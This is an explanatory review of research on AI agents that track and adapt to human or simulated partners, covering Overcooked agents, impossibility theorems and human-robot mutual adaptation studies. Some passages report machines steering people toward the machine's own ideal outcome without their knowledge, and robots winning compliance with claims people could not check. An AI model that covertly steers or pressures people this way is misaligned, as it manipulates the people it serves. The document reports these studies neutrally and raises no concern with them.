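TALENTS had mixed results with partners that did not change strategy. The kitchens were harder versions of the usual ones, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a time limit on orders. The table shows scores with unfamiliar partners for three agents built from the same pool of 24 agents with different preferences: TALENTS, an agent that uses Liang and colleagues' GAMMA method, and a plain best response trained directly with the pool.

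| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In Forced Coordination, the plain best response beat TALENTS with this pool and two others. The designers suggest that many of the generated partners are unskilled or uncooperative, and that an agent can earn almost nothing with them when a barrier makes it depend on its partner. The training method also favoured partners with whom the agent scored badly, so in this kitchen it kept returning to those the agent could learn least from, and recognising a partner's strategy is of little use if the agent has never learned a good response to it.

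### Tests with people

Wang and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers from a university and assigned each to one of four kitchens, so only about six people played in each. Nearly all were new to Overcooked and had at least five practice rounds. Each volunteer played two episodes, and the researchers compared the average scores. They compared the new agent with three others in each kitchen, and it scored significantly higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the new agent, and with so few people per kitchen the size of any advantage is uncertain.

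The TALENTS study was larger, with 119 participants who each played with all three agents in the last table, in Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination. Agent type significantly affected team score (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003), and TALENTS scored higher than both other agents (p < 0.05). The researchers removed games by inactive players, and the test's degrees of freedom suggest that about 86 people remained. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the plain best response on how smoothly the team worked and how much they trusted the agent.

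The three agents in that study differ in more than tracking, since only TALENTS has a separate response for each strategy. It might have done better with people because it identified its partner's type early and never needed to revise that. The designers could have tested this by also pairing people with the version without sharing, but they tried that version only with simulated partners.

People also act more slowly than the recorded programs. The game ran at ten timesteps per second, and people typically take three or four actions per second, so the designers slowed their agents to match. But the strategies in the library had learned to predict programs that act at every timestep, while people pause on most timesteps. A hesitant player might therefore resemble whichever strategy predicts the most waiting.

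### Changing between games

Other agents track a partner from one game to the next, which gives them more evidence for each decision but makes them slower to respond.

*CooT*'s agent, the Coordination Transformer, has no explicit library. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The researchers paired each of 36 simulated partners with its own best response and trained the network to predict the best response's next action from a record of five games. The network's weights stay fixed during play, and each new game replaces the oldest one in the record.

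The recovery time of 3.67 episodes is an average over six partner changes in Coordination Ring. One partner disliked standing still, one liked it, and one avoided picking up dishes. When the change was between the partner that disliked standing still and the one that liked it, the agent took six episodes to adjust in one direction and five in the other. Between the partner that liked standing still and the one that avoided dishes, it took two episodes in one direction and one in the other. It took six episodes to adjust from the partner that disliked standing still to the one that avoided dishes, but two in the other direction.

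A maximum of six games fits the design, because the record holds only games with the old partner in the first game after a change and none of them by the sixth. Adapting takes less time when the two partners are similar, because the old games are still a fair guide to the new partner. The average is rough because it is based on only six changes, and the partners were again programs that did not respond to the agent's actions.

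Choosing the record length involves the same trade-off as choosing the sharing rate. In Coordination Ring, the agent scored 33.9, 34.4, 41.1 and 36.0 with records of one, three, five and seven games. The researchers attribute the drop at seven games to outdated information. The differences are not much larger than the spread between training runs, which was about 4 points for the standard version, so five games may not be the best length.

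In the human study, a recovery of 3.67 games would have taken nearly half of a person's time with the agent. The Coordination Transformer averaged 63.5 points with people and was the favourite of half the participants, while the next best agent averaged 53.0 points. These results do not show how quickly the Coordination Transformer responded when a person changed strategy.

In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Li, Ni and colleagues studied Team Space Fortress, a game in which two players fly spaceships around a shielded fortress. One player, the bait, flies in close to draw the fortress's fire. While the fortress is firing, the back of its shield opens and the other player, the shooter, can destroy it. A team's score is the number of times it destroys the fortress in a one-minute game.

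Li and colleagues built a library of 13 bait programs and 11 shooter programs, and had every bait play with every shooter. When the agent plays with a person, it finds the program for that person's role that best predicts their recent actions. In the next game, it plays the policy of the partner that did best with that program. Each time, it starts from equal belief in every program and uses only a sliding record of recent actions, so an early wrong guess cannot persist. But the researchers point out that the agent may never settle on the right program.

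They first checked whether the library could describe people by having people play with fixed programs. Teams did better when the person's play resembled that of the program's best partner. When the person played the shooter, this resemblance accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in team scores. Part of that may be skill, because someone who plays like the best available shooter is probably a good shooter.

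In the main experiment, people played 15 games with one of three kinds of partner. The adaptive agent could change its policy between games. The fixed agent used one policy, chosen at random from the library, for the whole session. The random agent drew a new policy for every game. After removing poor data, Li and colleagues analyzed 42 people who played the shooter and 29 who played the bait, leaving out the first five games as practice.

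When the person was the shooter, teams with the adaptive agent scored 42.3 per cent higher than teams with the random agent (p = 0.008), but not significantly higher than teams with the fixed agent over the whole period (p = 0.122). The adaptive agent was ahead of both only in games six to eight, after which people with the fixed agent caught up. The fixed agent is the better comparison, because a person cannot get used to a random partner that changes every minute. That comparison shows that the adaptive agent saved people some time learning their partner's habits.

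When the person was the bait, the three kinds of team did about equally well (p = 0.52). The adaptive agent used the same shooter policy 90 per cent of the time, because it matched most people to the same bait program. People may have played the bait in much the same way, leaving little to track, or the library may have lacked programs that reflected the differences between them. Li and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data cannot show which is right.

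*Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* replaces the list of strategies with a continuous range. Its agent learned from Carroll and colleagues' recorded games between people. Because there were few recordings, the researchers assumed that people's policies differ in only a few ways. They represented each recorded player with a few numbers, which the network combines with the current situation by matrix multiplication to produce the probability of each action. For a new person, the agent starts with random numbers and, after each game, adjusts only those numbers to better predict that person's actions. Because the numbers can fall anywhere between those of the recorded players, the agent can follow a gradual change in strategy, whereas an agent with a short list of strategies would have to jump from one to another.

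Fifty people played with the new agent and four others in Counter Circuit, in games of 40 seconds. Each person played two games with each agent, with the agents in random order, and all five agents adapted between games. In the second game, the new agent scored 26 points, a little more than one soup is worth. This was significantly higher than the other four agents' scores (p < 0.05). The comparison ranks the five methods of adapting fairly, but it does not measure how much adapting helped, because it did not include an agent that stayed the same.

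### What the evidence for tracking leaves out

Wang and colleagues support their method with two theorems, one of which is that the agent's choice of response settles even if the person's policy changes over time. The proof assumes that the person keeps each policy until the agent has settled, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who switches sooner. The proof covers a simpler update that the agent makes from the score after each episode, but not the 20-action record it uses to track the person within a game.

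The other theorem states that the agent will do at least as well as one that keeps its earlier best response. It holds as the number of completed stretches goes to infinity, and only if the library contains every strategy the person might use. Wang and colleagues admit that this condition is seldom met, and suggest adding simple policies that always take the same action. These additions may complete the library in theory, but a policy that always presses "up" does not resemble how a person would play. The theorems explain why the method is sensible, but they do not show how quickly it will track a volunteer's strategy over two short games.

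The simulated partners' switches do not depend on what the agent does, and this limitation matters more with people. Wang and colleagues used the same random schedule of job changes for every agent they compared, so the partner would have dropped the onions at the same moment whether the agent was helping or standing in the way. The swap at timestep 1,200 and the partner changes in *CooT* did not depend on the agent's behavior either. These tests suit a partner who switches strategy, but not an adaptive one, whose next change may be a reaction to a change by the agent.

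Wang and colleagues recorded scores, and the TALENTS study recorded scores and questionnaire answers. Neither study measured whether anyone changed strategy during a game, so their results don't show that tracking caused better scores with people.

The agents could supply much of the missing evidence, because each one computes a belief about its partner at every timestep. The TALENTS paper plots these belief weights for a simulated swap, and the same plot could be made for the games with people. If a person took over the deliveries halfway through, the plot should show a lasting change in the leading strategy. Someone would need to check the plot by eye against the recorded games, because at a sharing rate of 0.4 many of the changes could be false alarms.

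Such a check would also show whether people's changes resemble switches between strategies in a library. A novice who gradually gets faster with the controls does not switch strategies at a particular moment. A program with a fixed list of strategies might match that person to "others" for the first minute and to "put onions in the pot" after that, and the agent would stop cooking alone when the match changed. That may be good enough for play, but it would be a poor record of how the person changed.

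## What happens when each side adapts to the other

In the guessing game, an agent could cope with a person who changed sides by copying the person's last move. Suppose the person copies too, and the agent opens with left and the person with right. In the second round, the agent goes right and the person goes left. Each player always matches the other's previous move, so they swap again in every later round and the team never scores.

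Two polite people do the same in a corridor when they keep stepping aside in the same direction. They get past each other only when one steps aside and the other doesn't. Suppose the person copies the agent's last move with probability $p$ and otherwise repeats their own, and the agent does the same with probability $q$. Once they match, they stay matched. Until then, the chance that they match in the next round is

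$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Two players who each copy 90 per cent of the time take between five and six rounds on average to match, while two who each copy half the time take two. If the agent never copies, a person who copies 90 per cent of the time matches it almost at once, but a person who copies 10 per cent of the time takes ten rounds on average, so the agent should do the copying with that person.

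How much the agent should follow the person depends on how the person reacts to it, which can change with experience. People will start to step aside if they learn that the agent never gives way, or stand still if they learn that it always does. If the agent changes its own behavior at the same time, the two adjustments can undo each other.

### What a different choice would have earned

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that no learning rule copes with every partner of this kind, even if the partner is always willing to forgive mistakes. In their setting, an agent and a partner repeat a simple game forever. Each chooses an action in every round, and a table gives the payoff. The agent knows the table but not the partner's strategy.

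They measure the agent's performance by its regret compared with the best alternative. The usual measure, external regret, keeps the partner's moves as they were. If the agent played $a_n$ and the partner $b_n$ in round $n$, with payoff $G(a_n, b_n)$, the external regret over $s$ rounds is the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{n=1}^{s}\big[G(e, b_n) - G(a_n, b_n)\big]$$

for the best alternative action $e$. Adaptive regret instead lets the partner react to the alternative:

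$$\max_{e}\; V(e, \phi) - V(\pi, \phi).$$

Here $V$ is the long-run average payoff per round, $\phi$ is the partner's strategy and $\pi$ is the agent's.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the difference matters. When two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, each would retaliate if the other defected. Defecting seems to earn more only if the other player's moves are assumed to stay the same. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, calculate that in their version of the game, two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each.

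### A partner who never forgives

Loftin and Oliehoek begin with a small game in which no strategy avoids adaptive regret.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The partner follows one of two strategies, and the agent does not know which. Under the first, the partner plays 1 until the agent plays 2, and then plays 3 forever. Under the second, the partner plays 2 until the agent plays 1, and then plays 3 forever. Under either strategy, the right action earns 2 in every round, and a single wrong action lowers the long-run average to 1.

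The agent must commit to an action in the first round, before it has learned anything. If it opens with action 1 with probability $q$, it can average at most $1+q$ with the first partner and $2-q$ with the second. The highest average it can guarantee with both partners is 3/2, by choosing its first action with a fair coin toss and repeating it. Its adaptive regret is then 1/2.

External regret would not measure this loss. If the agent opens with the wrong action, the partner plays 3 from then on, and both of the agent's actions earn 1 against 3. By this measure, the agent seems to have done as well as it could after the first round.

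### A partner who follows late

Permanent punishment is an odd way to cooperate, so Loftin and Oliehoek next consider only forgiving partners. They call a partner open-ended if the long-run average the agent earns by committing to a fixed action does not depend on when it commits or what happened before. The agent can then always recover from a mistake, but it does not know how long recovery will take.

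Fictitious play, a standard model of learning, shows how long that can be. A partner who uses it chooses the best response to the agent's whole record of past actions. Suppose the agent plays action 1 for $n$ rounds in the game above and then changes to action 2. The partner follows only once action 2 outnumbers action 1 in the record, which takes $n+1$ rounds. After 100 rounds of action 1, the agent therefore earns nothing for the next 101 rounds.

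An agent that tried action 2 for only 50 rounds would estimate its value as 0, when its long-run value is 2. Some earlier learning methods guarantee no adaptive regret, but only if trials of some fixed length are long enough to judge each action. With this partner, the necessary length grows with the length of the game. The tracking examples had the same problem, except that here the partner has the long memory.

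### Why no learning rule always works

The main theorem uses a game in which each player picks one of $N$ actions and the team scores 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. For any learning rule and any small positive number $\delta$, Loftin and Oliehoek construct an open-ended partner with whom the agent's adaptive regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2 .$$

With a tiny $\delta$, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and about 0.32 for ten. So with ten actions, the agent earns at least about 0.32 points per round less than it would have by playing the right action in every round. As the number of actions grows, the bound approaches 1/2.

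The proof builds one partner for agents that eventually settle on an action and another for agents that never stop exploring. With ten actions, they work as follows:

- **For an agent that settles**, the partner plays at random for long enough that the agent has almost certainly settled. There must be some action that the agent had at most a one in ten chance of settling on. From then on, the partner matches the agent only on that action and otherwise keeps playing at random. The agent averages at most about 0.2, and holding the right action would have earned 1.
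- **For an agent that keeps exploring**, the partner works out how long the agent is likely to hold its current action. The partner plays at random for that long and starts matching only if the agent goes on holding the action. Any action would eventually earn 1 per round, but the agent nearly always gives up too soon and averages about 0.1.

An agent could also decide at random whether to settle or keep exploring. Suppose that, when its partner plays at random, it keeps exploring forever with probability $\gamma$. Its regret per round is then at least $0.8-\gamma$ with the first partner and at least $0.8\gamma$ with the second. The agent does best when these two bounds are equal, at a $\gamma$ of about 0.44, but its regret is still about 0.36. The published formula gives a rounded-down value of 0.32.

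These partners are much stranger than people because they know the agent's learning rule and use it to defeat the agent, whether or not they gain by it. For example, a cook might wander at random until the agent had walked clockwise for longer than expected, without trying to make soup. The theorem concerns average payoffs over endless play, so it doesn't show how much an agent would lose in a 400-step episode. If the agent mixes settling and exploring, it may be impossible for any computer program to carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learning rule could succeed with every partner whose strategy a program can carry out.

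The theorem shows that any general guarantee must assume more about how the partner adapts than that the partner is willing to forgive.

### Assuming a sensible partner

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts rationally towards the shared goal. In one version of this assumption, people use a complicated strategy only if they expect it to beat every simpler one. A partner certain that the agent will always play 1 then has no reason to threaten permanent punishment, because always playing 1 is simpler and earns as much. But if the partner thinks the agent is equally likely to play 1 or 2, a strategy that adapts is worth the extra complexity.

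Another version limits how many layers of reasoning the partner uses. Strategies in the bottom layer never change, and each higher layer adapts to the ones below. This limit may exclude the partners in the proof, which do not respond sensibly to anything an agent would plausibly do. Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove that either assumption restores a guarantee. Layered training uses a related idea to prepare agents, and Liu and colleagues found that the problem might also be avoided when players' memory of distant rounds fades.

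Sensible play may still not be enough for cooperation when partners rely on private conventions. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, studied players who each keep their external regret low and cooperate well with one another. Such a group can open every game with a handshake, a sequence of moves that reveals what each player wants. If a stranger gets the sequence wrong, the others switch to a cautious strategy, and cooperation may never begin. If each player had six actions and the handshake took three moves, a stranger guessing at random would have a 1 in 216 chance of getting it right.

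An agent can do better if it first sees recordings of the group playing together. Loftin and colleagues propose that it imitate a member for the opening rounds and then commit to its own strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner about as much as before. A partner with low external regret will then settle on that reply or on something equally good.

The agent has to imitate only the opening, which reduces the data it needs. With two actions per player, the method's guarantee would require more than a billion times as many recordings to imitate 20 rounds instead of 5. The method assumes that the partner treats the agent like another member of the group, which people may not do with an AI.

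### Keeping a bar small

The theorem concerns a partner designed to make the agent fail. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested what people do when a machine adapts to them. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The cursor's position gave a number $h$ between −1 and 1. A machine chose another number, $m$, which the participants never saw. The bar grew and shrank with the person's cost,

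$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125},$$

while the machine tried to lower a cost of its own,

$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

The person's ideal outcome is $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$, and the machine's is $h = 0$ and $m = 0$. Their goals therefore overlap only partly, unlike those of two cooks who share a score. Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different rule for the machine and 20 new participants.

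In the first, the machine moved $m$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $h$ sixty times a second, because $m = h$ is its best response to any $h$. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of $\alpha$, in random order. At the smallest non-zero value, 0.003, the machine took about four seconds to close half the gap, and at 0.1 it took about a tenth of a second. At $\alpha = 0$, $m$ stayed at −0.2, and at $\alpha = 1$ it matched $h$ immediately.

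When the machine stays at −0.2, the person's best position is also −0.2. This pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can lower its cost by changing its own action alone. When the machine matches the cursor immediately, the bar behaves differently. Putting $m = h$ into the person's cost gives

$$c_H = 0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096,$$

which is lowest at $h = 0.2$. This outcome is a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. One side, the leader, picks the action that works out best for it once the other has made its best reply.

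As the calculations predicted, people's typical positions did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium with the slowest machine (p = 0.20) or from the Stackelberg equilibrium with the fastest (p = 0.49). The Nash result at $\alpha = 0$ is not surprising, because the researchers had fixed the machine at its Nash action and the person only had to find the best reply. The change as the machine got faster is more informative, because the person's instructions and costs stayed the same.

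According to the formulas, the person's cost falls from 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.08 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, while the machine's cost is 0.02 at both. The person did not have to work out what the machine was doing, because when the machine was fast, the bar already included its reply by the time the person judged whether a move had helped.

### Machines that learn how the person reacts

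In the second experiment, the machine played a rule of the form $m = Lh$, where $L$ sets how far it moves when the person moves. In some trials it added a small constant to $m$ and used the person's response to estimate how strongly they reacted to its moves. It then adopted the best rule for somebody who reacts that way, ran another pair of trials and revised its estimate, ten times in all.

This procedure should lead to a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each side correctly anticipates how the other will react to its moves and plays its best accordingly. $L$ should rise from 1 to about 1.35. People's reactions at the end matched the prediction (p = 0.31), but their positions stopped slightly short of the predicted ones (p = 0.02).

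Learning about the person left the machine worse off. Its predicted cost rises from 0.02 to 0.043, while the person's falls to 0.06. The person wants $m$ to be 0.7, and $m$ gets closer to that when the machine moves further for each movement of the cursor.

In the third experiment, the machine made no estimate of the person's reactions. It tried two slightly different values of $L$, compared its own costs, and moved $L$ in the cheaper direction. After ten rounds of this, people's typical positions were close to the machine's ideal outcome of zero. In theory, $L$ settles at 5/11, and the person's cost becomes

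$$c_H \approx 0.397h^2 + 0.096.$$

The person's best option is now to keep the cursor at zero, where the machine's cost function is lowest. This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding, chosen so that the other side's best reply produces the best outcome for the leader.

| Machine's rule | Where the pair should settle ($h$, $m$) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
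|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at −0.2 | Nash equilibrium (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Match the cursor immediately | Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimate the person's reactions and respond to them | Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium (0.28, 0.37) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjust its own rule to lower its own cost | Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

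The costs in the table are calculated from the formulas, and the measured results were close to them but did not match exactly. In the third experiment, the difference between people's final positions and zero narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and the final value of $L$ differed significantly from 5/11 (p = 0.01). Chasnov and colleagues got similar results with costs of a different mathematical form. They also repeated the third experiment with nine different ideal outcomes for the machine, and people's typical positions again moved to each one.

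In all three experiments, people responded sensibly to the bar they saw, but how well they did depended on the machine's rule, which they could not see. An agent that optimises its own score while a person adapts to it can therefore steer that person without a model of what the person wants.

### How speed and feedback interact

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the first experiment to two-dimensional actions, with 30 people in each version. The person moved the cursor horizontally and vertically to keep a circle small, and the machine adapted at one of five speeds. As before, machines that adapted faster moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium and lowered their costs.

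The machine did best at a medium speed, where its cost was close to zero. This probably reflects the game's design. The machine's ideal outcome lay halfway between the two equilibria, so people passed near it as the machine got faster. The result does not show that medium speeds are generally best for the machine.

Isa and colleagues then gave another 30 people more information by replacing the circle with a small map of the costs around the cursor, where lighter dots meant lower costs. The map moved them back towards the Nash equilibrium. Their cost was higher at the medium speed than at the slow speed, so the extra information did not reliably help.

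Each dot on the map showed what the person's cost would be at that position if the machine stayed where it was. This was nearly right with a slow machine, but with a fast one the costs changed as soon as the person moved towards a lighter dot. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when they could not anticipate the machine and on the colour at the cursor when the machine was fast. They did not measure where people looked, so this is a guess.

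Changing the machine's speed would not have changed where the pair settled if people had followed the slope of the number they were trying to lower as if the machine were standing still. Isa and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who tries a small movement, lets the machine react, and then judges the result. People seem to do something similar, at least when they have a single number to lower and a few seconds to explore.

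### When both sides share the score

Players in Overcooked have no conflicting interests, but they can still settle on a poor convention. Suppose two players score 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing B, neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though both would score more by choosing A.

How quickly the agent adapts can determine whether the pair switches from B to A. If the agent follows a person to A before they have judged the result, the person soon scores 2 and has a reason to stay. If the agent takes 20 rounds to follow, the person earns nothing during those rounds and may return to B just as the agent moves to A. In this game, an agent that follows quickly lets the person lead the pair to the best outcome, but only if the person thinks of trying A.

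People do not reliably find the outcome that is better for both of them when they play together. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks in which players tried to minimise effort. Pairs of people mostly ended at Nash equilibria, but individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. The prisoner's dilemma gives each player a selfish reason to defect, so this result may exaggerate the problem for teammates who share a score.

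People may try to lead an agent that learns. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an experiment with Stag Hunt, a game in which a player can catch a hare alone but needs the other player to catch a stag. People took significantly longer to move when playing with an agent that learned from rewards and costs than with agents that followed set strategies. The researchers thought that people might have been trying to guide the learning agent towards the stag. Another possible explanation is that people found the learning agent harder to predict.

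A pair can also settle quickly when each side adapts continuously. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot assisted people with a wrist movement while estimating their cost functions from how they moved. For a representative participant, the estimate levelled off after about 20 seconds. That is half the length of a 40-second game of Overcooked, where players also have to agree on routes and jobs.

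Following quickly is an advantage only if the agent is much faster than the person. An agent slowed to a human pace, as in the TALENTS study, has less time to respond between human moves. At similar speeds, two cooks who both try to follow can end up like the two players who copied each other. A fast agent would still need some evidence that the person was leading, because stepping aside to let the agent through looks much like choosing a new route.

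## Planning around how readily a person adapts

An agent could better decide whether to insist on its own plan or yield to the person's if it knew how likely the person was to switch to the agent's. The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model represents that likelihood as one number, which a robot estimates from the person's reactions while they work together. The model is one way to make the kind of assumption about the partner that any guarantee of cooperation requires, according to Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility result.

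Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced the model in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, using the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. If they turn the table clockwise, the robot ends up facing the door, and its forward-facing sensor can see the exit. If they turn it anticlockwise, the robot faces away. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer anticlockwise. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

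### One number for willingness to adapt

A "mode" is a way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise. In the model, the person looks back over the last $k$ steps and works out which mode they and the robot have each mostly followed. If the modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keeps their own. The value of $\alpha$ ranges from 0 for a person who never switches to 1 for a person who always does. The model also allows a small chance that the person does something else.

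The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ when it meets somebody new, so it keeps a probability $b(\alpha)$ for each possible value. After a disagreement, it updates these probabilities according to what the person does next:

$$b'(\alpha) \propto \begin{cases} \alpha\, b(\alpha) & \text{if the person switches} \\ (1-\alpha)\, b(\alpha) & \text{if the person refuses.} \end{cases}$$

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, used five possible values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and started with all five equally likely. One refusal then lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second lowers it to 0.17. The opening clash of a game doesn't count as a refusal, because the person has not yet seen what the robot wants.

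The robot then plans its actions to earn the most reward on average, treating $\alpha$ as a hidden part of the situation. If the robot insists on its own choice, the person may adapt, and their response also gives the robot evidence about $\alpha$. The robot can therefore choose to disagree when a clash would do little harm. For example, it might test its partner in the middle of a room, before the two reach a narrow corridor.

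### When insisting stops paying

Suppose that turning the table the robot's way is worth 11 points, turning it the person's way is worth 10, and every clash costs 0.3. Half of all people have $\alpha = 0.2$ and the other half have $\alpha = 0.8$. If the robot's average estimate is $\bar\alpha$, insisting once more gains

$$\bar\alpha\,(11-10) - 0.3$$

points on average, compared with yielding now.

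Reluctant people refuse 80 per cent of the time and willing people refuse 20 per cent of the time. After two refusals, the probability that the person is reluctant is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94.$$

| Refusals so far | Probability that $\alpha = 0.2$ | Average estimate of $\alpha$ | Average gain from insisting once more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
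| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.21 | −0.09 |

The robot should therefore insist twice and then yield. Compared with yielding at once, this plan gains 0.21 points on average, while insisting until the person gives in gains only 0.06. A reluctant person gives in after five clashes on average, which lose 1.5 points to gain 1.

The penalty for a clash matters as much as how readily the person adapts. If the penalty were 0.1, the robot should never yield, because trying again is worthwhile even with a person whose $\alpha = 0.2$. If it were 0.6, the robot should yield immediately.

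The length of the person's memory, $k$, also affects what the robot infers. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set $k = 1$, and in 23 per cent of the samples the robot and the person kept swapping modes. The robot switched to the person's mode just as the person switched to the robot's, and then the person went back to their original choice. The robot compared that move only with its own mode one step earlier, which was the person's original choice, so it inferred that the person had adapted. With $k = 3$, the robot could detect that the person had mostly stuck to one mode, so it counted the return as a refusal to adapt.

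### Tests with people

The 69 participants in the table-carrying study worked online, clicking buttons and watching videos of the robot's response. The researchers started the table turned slightly towards the worse position to make that choice attractive, and kept only people who chose it, so every pair began with a disagreement. One group worked with a robot that planned around $\alpha$, and another with a robot that never yielded. A third group swapped roles with the robot in a practice round so that it could learn their preference and follow it.

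In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Only the arm could move anything, so a robot rewarded only for the result could have ignored the joystick. The researchers therefore penalised the robot 0.32 points for each step on which it seemed to disagree with the person, and set the rewards for the two bottles at 11 and 10. The robot also had to infer which bottle the person wanted, because pushing the joystick forward fits either one. It kept a joint belief about the person's mode and $\alpha$, and updated it with each joystick movement.

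The third study, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), returned to the table task and let the robot speak. The robot could issue a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", or give a reason, "I think I know the best way of doing the task". The model has a separate probability that the person obeys a command, and in it a reason can raise $\alpha$. The researchers estimated how common each value of $\alpha$ was by dividing the number of times each earlier participant switched by the number of times that participant disagreed with the robot. The silent, commanding and reason-giving versions of the robot all planned around their estimates and could yield.

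| Study | Robot | People who ended up with the robot's choice | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, 69 people | Never yields | All, since the task could not end otherwise | Lower than for the planning robot (p = 0.048) |
| | Plans around $\alpha$ | 57% | |
| | Learns the person's preference | 26% | Planning robot rated no worse, within half a point out of five |
| Bottles, 51 people | Never yields | The arm always took the robot's bottle | Lower than for the planning robot (p = 0.010) |
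| | Plans around $\alpha$ | 56% in the last of three rounds | 3.94 out of 5 |
| | Follows the person | 2 of 17 people changed bottle in any round | Not significantly different from the planning robot |
| Table with speech, 151 people | Silent | 60% | |
| | Can give a reason | 79% | Not shown to match the silent robot |
| | Can give commands | 100% | Equivalent to the silent robot, within half a point |

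More people adopted the robot's plan when the robot planned around $\alpha$, how readily a person adapts, than when it followed them. The difference was significant in the table study (p = 0.036), and the planning robot's teams also scored higher in the bottle study (p = 0.001). But a robot that never yielded always got the better result, so the planning robot's advantage over it was greater trust from its human partners.

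The evidence for that gain is weaker than the evidence for persuasion. In the table study, people agreed more strongly that the planning robot was trustworthy, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the team. In the bottle study, the researchers told people in the planning and following groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They describe no such warning for people whose robot never yielded. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from these people's surprise when the arm ignored them.

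Commands worked significantly better than silence (p < 0.001) or reasons (p = 0.003), while reasons and silence did not differ significantly. When the researchers tried a firmer sentence, "I know the best way of doing the task", with 52 more people, 90 per cent adapted, not significantly more than the 79 per cent for the original sentence. Several people doubted the robot, and one commented, "he thinks that he knows better than me." They had no way to check its claim, because nothing in the task showed them that the robot could see the door better from one side.

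### Learning how a partner responds

A table can turn only two ways, so one push shows which way a person wants to turn it. Picking up an onion shows less about a cook's plan, because the cook might be filling the nearer pot, filling the farther one or clearing the counter. Planning also gets harder as the list of possible plans grows. With two plans and a memory of three steps for each side, there are 64 possible histories, and with ten plans there are a million. If the person invents a plan that isn't on the list, the model treats it as a random slip and doesn't update its estimate of $\alpha$.

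Other researchers have tried to learn the strategies, and how they change, from play. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, call their method Learning and Influencing Latent Intent, or LILI. It describes the partner's strategy in episode $i$ with a short list of numbers, $z^i$. The strategy stays fixed during the episode and then changes in a way that depends on what happened:

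$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the agent's record of the episode. One network reads the last episode and predicts the partner's next strategy, and a second network checks the prediction by using it to reconstruct the next episode's events and rewards. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over many episodes, not just the current one. If ending an episode in a certain way leads the partner to a strategy that suits the agent, the agent learns to end it that way.

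In one simulation, the agent chased a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one step clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. An agent trained to maximize reward only in the current episode went straight to the target. The LILI agent deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target near the agent's starting point, where it was easy to reach.

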